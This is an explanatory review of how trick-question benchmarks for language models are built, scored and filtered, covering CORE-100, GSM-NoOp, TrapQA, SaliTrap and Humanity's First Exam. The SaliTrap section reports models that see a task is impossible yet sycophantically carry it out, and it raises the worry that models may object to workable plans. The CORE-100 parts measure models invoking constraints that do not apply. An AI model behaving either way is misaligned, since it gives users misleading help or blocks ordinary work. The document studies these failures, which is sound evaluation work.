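Researchers tested four models on CORE-100 with three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity after correction for the number of tests. In that combination, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's p_A almost unchanged but raised its p_R by 0.049, which means it slightly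 increased over-activation.

A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most salient object or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's p_R by 0.31 and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. Its p_A barely changed, so a test without pairs would not have shown the drop in selectivity.

On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%, even though the model became worse at noticing constraints. The share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts with a constraint but rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on prompts without one.

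GPT-5.4 improved on both types of prompt in HOB, so over-activation can't explain every gain there. HOB and CORE-100 differ in their pairs, response format and scoring, and the researchers couldn't determine which of these caused the different results. They also tried only one wording of each instruction, so another might work better.

### A judge that marked right answers wrong

An LLM judge's errors can look like over-activation in the model being tested. GPT-5.4 graded 480 CORE-100 responses in two ways. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, its verdict was right every time. When it was also given a description of the scenario's constraint, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on the versions where that constraint no longer applied.

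The judge had applied the constraint indiscriminately, which is the same error the benchmark is meant to detect. The main CORE-100 scores avoid this problem because the models had to choose between two actions, and a simple program read their choices.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a companion paper by three of the same researchers, reports much more over-activation after similar instructions. The instructions widened the average gap between accuracy with and without the constraint by more than 40 points. However, a single LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, graded all the responses. The instructions made models mention the requirement much more often, and the judge could have counted a mention as a decision based on it. The results don't establish this, but they aren't directly comparable with the CORE-100 scores.

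A forced choice makes grading easier but excludes some of the best answers. A person giving advice might say "walk, unless the car is still at home", which shows that they understand both halves of the pair. CORE-100 can't credit that answer or measure how often models would give it in an ordinary conversation.

### Evidence from inside two models

CORE-100 measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether a model that misses a constraint fails to represent it or represents it without using it. Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for the constraint in the internal activations of two open models. From these activations, a simple classifier could identify whether the constraint applied, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the models encode the necessary information but don't reliably use it.

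The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the two versions of a scenario contain different words and the classifier may have detected the different wording rather than the constraint. A partial-input test could help too, by checking whether a classifier can distinguish the versions using only the changed words.

The researchers also copied an internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint into the processing of one that did not. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the score for the right answer by 6.4 points on the same logarithmic scale as the distance sweeps, which multiplies the odds by about 590. When they did the same with prompts from which the constraint had been removed, the score fell by only 0.8 points. This is better evidence that the copied state carries information the model can use selectively. In GPT-OSS-20B, the procedure had almost no effect.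 The researchers changed only one layer at a time, so the relevant information may influence that model's answer at a different stage.

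## Wrong answers that do not show a lack of understanding

A model can miss a trick question even if it has the ability that the question is supposed to test. It also has to read the text or picture correctly, ignore irrelevant details, cope with the other instructions in the prompt and give its answer in a form that the grader recognises. If each of these four steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a model that never fails at the tested ability will still score only

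0.95⁴ ≈ 81%.

To find out which step failed, a tester can change that step and leave the rest of the question alone.

### Letters and tokens

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry". A model asked to count the r's therefore doesn't receive the individual letters and has to rely on what it has learned about how each token is spelled. If it gets the number wrong, it may be able to count but not know the spelling well enough.

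The control is to write the word with spaces between the letters, so that each letter usually gets its own token. A model that fails on the normal word but succeeds on the spaced one can count. The word should be unusual, because models may have memorised the answer to the famous strawberry question. A model can also separate the letters itself by spelling the word out before it counts, which may be why reasoning mode removed nearly all the letter-counting errors in the 2026 test of six models.

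### Irrelevant numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. ("No-op" is a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.)

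In one GSM-NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
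| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The middle column is the control for the last one, since both need the same calculation. These models could do the calculation, and the extra clause caused most of the errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning, and that examples in the prompt can't fix this. But in their own tests, including eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt improved some models a great deal and made little difference to others.

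Another explanation is that the models treated the clause as relevant because details in school problems nearly always are. One question asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The loaves cost $90 and the muffins $30, so the expected answer is $60. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference after leaving out the donated items. The word "if" suggests that the donation should matter, so their answer could come from a reasonable reading of a badly written question. The kiwi mistake is harder to defend, because the size of a kiwi doesn't affect the count. Scores from schoolchildren on the same questions would show how misleading the clauses are, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report none.

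Critics have mostly disputed a different claim in the paper, that new names and numbers alone lower the scores. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object to the statistical test behind it, which treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. For Phi-3-mini's 85%, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 3.6 points.

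The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 78% to 92%, which includes the model's 80.7% score on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. The criticism explains little of the much larger drops on GSM-NoOp.

None of these scores are for current models, although people still commonly cite the paper, as the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out. CORE-100, the set of matched pairs about unstated requirements, provides some indirect evidence from 2026. An irrelevant clause had almost no effect on any of the ten models tested, but those clauses weren't written to look like part of a sum. Changing the numbers may still lower scores in languages other than English. On MGSM-Pro, a version of the test in nine languages, scores fell sharply in many languages with little training text, according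 to Mila's page on the researcher Kosei Uemura.

### The surrounding prompt

In Jo's first car wash study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with a template that asks for the situation, task, action and result in turn. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct responses, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 85% to 95% when Jo added a user profile, and to 100% with further background about the user's situation.

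The template came from InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) then tested whether the template still worked inside the program's full prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With the template in a ten-line prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs. With the same template in the long prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 runs for one job candidate's profile and 6 of 20 for another's.

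Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before working through the template. One response began "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A model writes its response from beginning to end, so later reasoning can't change an answer the model has already written.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt also includes instructions to act as a job candidate, keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, and quote exact figures. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time or move the template to the end. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without the template in the follow-up, so the results don't show how much of the perfect score was due to the template and how much to the newer model.

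A benchmark score describes a model together with a prompt. Sonnet 4.6 could score 0% or 100% on the same question, depending on the prompt, and only the low score would suggest that it didn't know a car wash needs a car.

### Answer format

Jo's first scoring program gave every version of the prompt 0%. It searched each response for the words "walk" and "drive", and classified any response that contained both as ambiguous. Jo replaced it with a program that looked for recommendations, such as "should drive". The new program also had to delete the asterisks that mark bold text, because they had broken up these phrases. Without these corrections, Jo would have reported that no prompt helped.

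A required format can also make the answer itself worse. According to Jo, Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that strict format requirements reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%. For example, if the first field in a form is the answer, the model must answer before it can write out any reasoning. A tester can check for this by letting the model respond freely and then asking it to fill in the form. Checking some of the marks by hand would catch mistakes like those of Jo's first program.

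### Misread images

When a question includes a picture, a model can also fail by misreading the image, as happened in most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Suppose a photo shows eight ice cubes in a pan on a lit stove, and the question is how many will be left in ten minutes. A model that answers "eight" may not know that ice melts, or it may have missed the flame.

A tester can separate these causes by asking the model two more questions. The first is only whether the stove is on. The second is the original question with a written description in place of the photo. If the model answers correctly from the description but not from the photo, it probably misread the photo. The description should also mention several other objects, because describing only the ice and the flame would draw attention to the detail that decides the answer.

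### Testing the facts separately

A model that reads a question correctly may still lack a fact that the answer depends on. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents TrapQA, a benchmark designed to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it knows but does not use. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then a detail that rules one of them out.

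One description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten, except for the detail that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model also has to say whether each man received the prize. If it answers both questions correctly but still chooses Einstein, it failed to use facts it had.

Hu and colleagues tested four models, each with two reasoning settings. The table shows five of the eight combinations.

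| Model and setting | All questions wrong | Wrong when it knew both facts | Share of errors where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |

Gemini knew both facts for 97.7% of the questions, so nearly any mistake it made would fall into the group in the last column. Its result in that column doesn't show that it was the worst at using what it knew. The middle column is a better measure of that, and there Gemini did as well as Claude with high reasoning. Gemini also helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

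Lucky guesses on the separate questions can't explain much of this. Someone who answers two yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin is as likely to get both wrong as both right. Claude with low reasoning got both wrong 25 times and both right 2,233 times, so coin tosses would explain only about 25 of the 2,233. Informed guesses might explain more. Mistakes in the answer key also matter less than usual, because a model that gives the true answer to the separate question will be marked wrong there too, which keeps that item out of the group where it "knew both facts".

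When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations made no errors and the worst erred 3.4% of the time. The models could evidently apply the decisive detail when the prompt supplied it, but they had trouble recalling it while answering a question about something else.

Hu and colleagues believe that a more common association pushes the right fact aside. In their theory,

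P(tempting answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (F_tempting / F_correct) × (C_tempting / C_correct),

where F is how often the association behind an answer occurs in the training data and C is how strongly that association leads to the answer. The derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the decisive detail is in the prompt and is supposed to change the balance. Hu and colleagues say they made the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and that stronger evidence in a prompt can outweigh a common association.

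They couldn't measure these frequencies because they had no access to the training data. They did test a simpler possibility, that models choose the more famous scientist, but found the opposite, since all eight combinations made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. TrapQA is therefore good evidence that models sometimes fail to use facts they know, but it doesn't establish that tempting associations cause these failures.

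A smaller part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions with two options. In an example from the project page of Hu and colleagues, a building office scans and shreds any paper it receives, and a rebate form requires the original receipt for a washing machine. The correct answer is to give the office a copy. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%. The details that decide the answer are mostly in the text, so missing knowledge is a less likely cause of the errors, but this part has no separate questions to rule it out.

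### Noticing a trap and acting on it

SaliTrap, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* in July 2026, combines irrelevant numbers with an impossible task. In one example, a worker has to move 300 kg of sand using a funnel that must stay open at the bottom. Each load can weigh up to 8 kg, and each trip costs 8 yuan. The question is how many trips the worker needs and what they cost in total. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would fall through the funnel.

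Other tasks involve buying groceries with amusement-park tokens, or studying tomorrow to improve the result of an exam that is already over. An LLM judge sorts the responses into five groups:

- *Strict pass*: the model identifies the problem straight away and declines the task.
- *Refusal*: it declines without showing that it understands why.
- *Sycophantic compliance*: it points out the problem early but carries out the task anyway.
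- *Hijacked*: it starts calculating and notices the problem only later.
- *Hard fail*: it never mentions the problem.

Only a strict pass counts as avoiding the trap. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest strict-pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models were below 30%. The strict-pass and compliance rates add up to the rate at which a model noticed the problem early, whatever it did next.

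| Model | Noticed early | Avoided the trap | Complied anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1% | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.3% | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 66.3% | 23.9% | 42.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 32.6% | 8.8% | 23.8% |

The first four models noticed the problem about equally often. Claude's avoidance rate was twice GLM's because the two models acted differently after noticing it. MiniMax usually missed the problem or noticed it late.

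Wu and colleagues report that GLM complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap. That figure leaves out all the responses in which GLM recognised the trap and declined. With those included, GLM complied in 62% (44.0 / 71.1) of the responses in which it noticed the trap early. The judge's instructions may also count some sensible responses as compliance. A model that says the funnel won't work and then plans the same trips with a bucket has been helpful, but the judge could mark it down for "lengthy computation or planning".

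Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. They kept tasks that made at least one strong model fail, and rewrote those whose trap was too easy to spot. They also report no results for humans or for solvable versions of the tasks, such as the same job with a bucket. A model that objected to every plan would still need to name the right problem to pass, but without solvable versions, the benchmark can't show how often a model would object to plans that work.

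Solvable versions would also help explain the effect of the numbers. Models avoided the trap less often in tasks with more numbers, but those tasks also differed in other ways. A better test would remove the numbers from a task and leave everything else unchanged.

### Asking again without the task

To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues returned to the cases in which four of them had complied. They asked about each case in three ways. In the *hint*, they warned the model that the task might be impossible. In the *reveal*, they told it that the task was a trap and asked it to explain why. In the *bare question*, they dropped the task and asked only whether the underlying claim was realistic. The table shows how often the model then gave a fully correct response.

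| Way of asking | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Reveal | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Bare question | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect "elicitation, not competence", meaning that the models have the knowledge but the task doesn't bring it out. That is almost true by definition for the cases they asked about again, because the models had already pointed out the problem in their original responses. The hard fails, in which a model never mentioned the problem, would be more informative, but Wu and colleagues didn't ask about those again. The bare questions also need some true claims as controls, such as that a bucket can carry sand, because otherwise a model could do well by calling everything unrealistic.

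### Whether knowledge counts if it has to be coaxed out

One side of the dispute holds that a model has the knowledge if it can explain the problem when asked, even if it did badly on the original task. TrapQA supports this view better than SaliTrap does, because its separate questions don't mention the scientist puzzle or warn of a trap. If a model lacked the facts, no change to the prompt could reliably bring them out, but if it had them and didn't use them, a better prompt may be enough. In SaliTrap, an instruction to check that the tools and conditions suit the task raised GLM's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4%. But SaliTrap has no solvable tasks, so it can't show whether GLM also became more likely to reject good plans. Similar instructions rarely improved selectivity on CORE-100.

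Others argue that the ability that matters is using knowledge without a reminder. People who ask for advice don't usually know that their question contains a trap, so they can't be expected to add a warning. GLM's results also suggest that noticing a trap isn't enough to avoid it. With the instruction, its hard fails dropped from 27.1% to 0.4%, but it still failed to avoid the trap in 42.6% of tasks.

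The more a reminder gives away the answer, the less a correction tells us about the model's understanding. In the first car wash study, Jo responded to wrong answers by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no other instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then corrected itself in 19 of 20 runs. Since the question points out the mistake, these corrections show that the model could follow the objection, but not that it could have thought of the objection itself. Jo suggests "Are you sure?" as a more neutral question.

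| What the model gets right | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A separate question about the fact | The model has the fact |
| The original question, after a hint that names the problem | It can apply the fact once someone identifies what matters |
| The original question, after a general instruction to check | It can find the problem when told to look for one |
| The original question, with no help | It can find and use the fact unprompted |

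Each claim can be true of a model that fails on the rows below it, so the two sides can agree on the results and still disagree about the word "understanding". Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's everyday advice needs evidence for the last row. A developer who wants to fix the errors also needs evidence for the other rows, because fixing one kind of error can make another worse. *PRISM* (2026) tested 24 models and scored missing knowledge, reasoning errors and failures to follow instructions separately. It found that attempts to reduce errors often reduced one of these kinds but made the others worse.

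## Selecting questions and checking the answers

Some answers are marked wrong because the benchmark's creators kept a flawed question or wrote a mistaken answer key. How they select questions also affects every score, including the human score they report.

Humanity's First Exam (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) is a good example because it reports how many questions each step removed. Only some of its 544 questions are tricks. Many are simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam.

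### From 321 questions to 136 families

The researchers began with elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions to test the same skills. Each question had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and simple enough that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

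They then wrote four variants of each question, changing names, clause order or layout but not the skill being tested. At least one model, this time out of seven, also had to get each variant wrong. An original question and its variants make up a *family*.

| Step | Families left |
|---|---|
| Original questions that met the conditions | 321 |
| Four suitable variants written | 315 |
| At least three of four people solved the original | 251 |
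| Passed the audit | 136 |

During the audit, the researchers removed a family if the original question or at least two variants had a problem such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four questions.

The human test removed some tricks because they fooled people. On one question about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Because the exam leaves out the tricks that people fell for most, it can't show whether models fall for tricks more often than people do.

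### Right once and right every time

Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, Kelly and colleagues report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k are right. If c of n answers are right, the formulas are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

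Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six runs. Its ordinary accuracy (pass@1) is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Every choice includes at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 choices leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

The researchers score a family by multiplying the pass^4 scores of its four questions. The result is the chance that all 16 runs, four per question, are correct. If the model in the example got each question right five times out of six, its family score would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1%.

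The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Family scores are lower because a family counts as correct only if all 16 runs are right. If each run had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶) would have no errors. The actual scores were much higher because the errors clustered on certain questions.

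GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 was 97.8% and its pass@4 was 97.9%, so extra tries made almost no difference. It consistently failed about 11 of the 544 questions and nearly always answered the rest correctly.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack an ability, since these models solved nearly every family at least once in 16 runs. This standard is easy to meet because one right answer to any of a family's four versions is enough. If a model fails another version every time, it may be unable to solve that version, or the version may be flawed.

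The exam mainly tests skills other than spotting tricks, since misread images account for 73% of wrong answers. An LLM judge assigned the causes, and a second judge chose the same cause in 84% of the cases both judged.

### How a model filter changes the scores

*Model-based filtering* means keeping only the candidate questions that one or more chosen models got wrong. The rule in Humanity's First Exam may sound demanding, but a question can satisfy it by chance. Suppose that five models each have a 95% chance of answering a question correctly. Four tries each make 20 answers, and the chance of at least one error is

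1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Most questions of this kind would qualify, even though all five models nearly always answer them correctly. For the variants, using seven models with four tries each would raise a question's chance of qualifying to 76%.

Scoring the models on the same 20 answers would make them look worse than they are. Twenty answers contain one error on average, but for the questions that qualify, the average is 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56 errors. The models would appear 92% accurate, but would score 95% on new answers to the same questions. Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting new answers for the final scores. Also, 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting the questions.

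However, new answers don't restore the easy questions that the filter removed. Imagine a model that answers 99% of 10,000 everyday questions correctly. If a filter keeps 200 of them, including all 100 that the model gets wrong, the model's score drops to 50%. That score is accurate for those 200 questions, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model makes mistakes in everyday use.

### How wrong keys accumulate

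Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key. Models that give the true answers to these will seem to fail, so all 50 get through the filter. If models also fail 10% of the 950 sound questions, another 95 get through. The share of bad questions rises from 5% of the candidates to

50 / (50 + 95) ≈ 34%

of the survivors. A model that answered everything correctly would score only 66%. The problem grows as models improve. If they failed only 2% of the sound questions, just 19 of those would get through, and about 72% of the survivors would be bad.

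In Humanity's First Exam, the audit removed 115 of the 251 remaining families (46%) for wrong keys, ambiguity, variants that had changed the task, or trouble with automatic grading. Kelly and colleagues don't give a total for each reason, so the rate of wrong keys can't be worked out from this figure. The human test had probably already caught most of the wrong keys for original questions, since an original question with a wrong key could survive only if at least three people gave the same wrong answer.

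Even so, the human test poorly predicted which families would pass the audit. The audit removed 46% of families whether all four people had solved the original question (73 of 159) or only three had (42 of 92). One likely reason is that people tried only the original questions, while many of the problems may have been in the variants.

Other benchmarks provide more direct evidence that bad items are concentrated among the ones models fail. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, are broken.

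Scale AI and the other organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, also looked for questions that models failed. Scale AI says they collected more than 70,000 trial questions, selected 13,000 for expert review and kept 3,000. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check it fully. The company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers, though a later check by the exam's creators put the error rate at 18%.

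In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions in the current version of Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the written solution, which doesn't count toward scores. When the reviewers corrected the question or the answer, models' scores on those items rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the reviewers used models' solutions as supporting evidence, which could have biased the corrected answers toward those that models tend to give.

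### Whether filtering distorts rankings

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting questions that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. One objection is that selecting questions this way can favor a model that is different from the model used to select them, but no better. Suppose two models each fail ten of 100 questions, with no failures in common. If a benchmark keeps only the ten that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%. Using the second model to select the questions would reverse the ranking.

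One objection to keeping only the questions that a particular model gets wrong is that this removes questions testing skills the model has already mastered. If the model used as the filter never makes arithmetic mistakes, no arithmetic question will get through, and the benchmark can't reveal that another model is bad at arithmetic.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested such effects on 18 language models, all much smaller than today's. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains simple classifiers on a chosen model's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats until few questions qualify for removal. They used each model in turn as the filter and scored all 18 on the questions that remained.

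On MNLI, an inference test, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would score 33%. The models' ranking changed with the filter. When the filter and the tested model were built on the same base model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Strong filters also kept more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on questions with doubtful answers.

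Phang and colleagues note that some of the change in model rankings could be noise. If all the scores are between 35% and 45%, a few answers can change the order. They still consider filtering workable, but recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring difficulty with the models used to filter the questions.

Filtering with many models at once reduces the bias. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that a model on the panel can't gain from its own vote if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Its vote matters only when the other models' results leave a question at the threshold, in which case the question stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model solves it.

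Li measured this penalty on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, by assembling random panels from archived results. On a panel of eight, a member scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. On a panel of 96, the penalty was 0.39 points. When four of the eight panel members came from the same line of models, other models in that line scored 0.66 points lower than with a more varied panel, even though they hadn't voted.

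Small penalties like these rarely reverse a ranking. MMLU-Pro, the ten-option knowledge test, leaves out questions that more than half of eight filter models answered correctly. Li found that this changed the order of models more than random selection would, but mainly among models that were close to guessing and among descendants of Llama 2, whose family supplied four of the eight filter models. Among the filter models and unrelated models, no reversal was statistically reliable. Li also found no reliable reversals in three selected sets of programming tasks, including one chosen by difficulty for models.

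The panel of models used to select questions for Humanity's First Exam eventually had three Gemini models, three Claude models and one GPT model. GPT models later took four of the top six places. The selection may have put Gemini and Claude models at a disadvantage, but an effect as small as the one in Li's study would explain little of the ranking. The comparison with Li's study is only rough, because in this exam a single error by one model was enough to keep a question. Repeating the selection with other panels would better show how much the choice of panel affected the ranking.

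The main argument for filtering is that ordinary questions no longer separate strong models. Bowman and Dahl note that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Instead of filtering, they would prefer much larger or harder tests with reliable answers, but these are expensive. They estimate that a set of 500,000 simple questions with ten human labels each would cost more than $1 million.

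Filtering reduces the number of questions testers run, but it doesn't add information. Suppose two models score 98% and 99% on 1,000 questions, and both get the same 800 right. Filtering out those 800 changes their scores to 90% and 95%. The gap looks wider, but it still comes from a difference of ten questions.

Li cites a real example of this from SWE-bench Verified. Counting only the tasks that just some of the top systems had solved widened the spread of scores, but no two neighbours in the ranking differed by a statistically reliable amount. To get more information, testers would need to use the resources saved by filtering to write and check more hard questions. They could also keep a random sample of unfiltered questions to estimate how often models fail on ordinary ones.

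### Checking the answer key

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have people answer the questions without seeing it. In *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions that fit a given character, three outside experts did this for 176 questions. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and upheld the key each time.

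Asking people whether a given answer is right is a weaker check than having them answer the question themselves, because they may accept an answer they wouldn't have reached. In *MisleadQA* (2026), both annotators approved 149 of 150 questions. They judged whether the texts supported the answers and assumed the source facts were correct, so a false fact could have passed. This check was easier to pass than the one in *HEART-Bench*, so the result can't be compared directly with the 157 of 176 there.

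Question writers can find some mistakes themselves. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors had to write a full solution to each of their questions, and this revealed errors in several of them. They also rechecked every question that no model had solved.

If time is short, it makes sense to start by checking the questions that models got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right, and found two wrong answer keys in a high-school statistics exam. The three BrainBench questions that no model got right would be obvious candidates for such a review.

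One variant in Humanity's First Exam asks about spatial relations, and 15 of the 18 models failed it at least once, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions in its family had only 11 wrong answers in total. The family passed the audit, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test any variants on people, so nobody knows how many people would get this one right.

Testers who review only the questions that models fail will miss those where the answer key is wrong and the models give the same wrong answer. Reviewing only failures also biases the scores upward, because correcting the key for a question that every model failed can only turn failures into passes. Testers should also check a random sample of the questions that models pass.

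A tester can drop a question or accept both answers if careful people still disagree about it, as they might about Bowman and Dahl's example of whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich.

### Setting a human baseline

A *human baseline* is the score of a sample of people on the same questions. In Humanity's First Exam, four people tried each question, none of whom had written or reviewed it. They worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators, web search or AI. They took a median of 1.5 minutes per question. The models had no tools either. Kelly and colleagues don't report how they recruited these people or whether they paid them.

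People answered 80.3% of the original 315 questions correctly. For the 136 that remained in the exam, the figure is 90.8%, although it comes from the same people and the same answers. The rule that at least three of four people had to solve each question guaranteed a final figure of at least 75%. All four people had solved 86 of the remaining questions and three had solved the other 50, so the score is

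(86 × 4 + 50 × 3) / (136 × 4) = 494 / 544 ≈ 90.8%.

The 251 questions that passed the human test averaged 90.8% before the audit, so the whole rise came from that test.

Removing hard questions explains part of the rise, and luck explains some of it too. Suppose all 315 questions were equally hard and everyone had an 80.3% chance of answering each one correctly. The rule would keep the questions on which people happened to do well, and their average on those would be 87.6%. A new group of people would still score 80.3% on them. The real questions did differ in difficulty, so luck probably explains a smaller part of the rise, but measuring how much would require testing a new group. The human reference for CORE-100 has the same weakness.

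Even with this advantage, people scored 90.8% on single answers, below the best models' 96% to 98%. People's score also isn't comparable to the models' 85.8% for whole families, because no person had to get 16 answers in a row right. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each answer would get all 16 right only 21% of the time.

A fair baseline needs decisions on at least five points:

- *Sample*: recruit people from the group that the claim is about, and enough of them for each question. With only four people, a question that half the population gets wrong still has a 31% chance of passing a three-out-of-four rule. A small baseline, such as SimpleBench's, also has a wide margin of error.
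- *Incentives*: pay people for right answers. Otherwise, careless answers can make a question look hard, as may have happened in the two-button survey about the car wash.
- *Time*: let people reread the question, and report how long they took.
- *Instructions*: give people the same wording, answer options and tools as the models. If the models' prompt warns of tricks, people should see the warning too.
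- *Separate groups*: use one group of people to select the questions and another to set the baseline.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide whether each answer matched the key. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. This review could only catch cases where Gemini was too strict. Kelly and colleagues report no similar review of the answers Gemini accepted, so they may have missed cases where it was too lenient.

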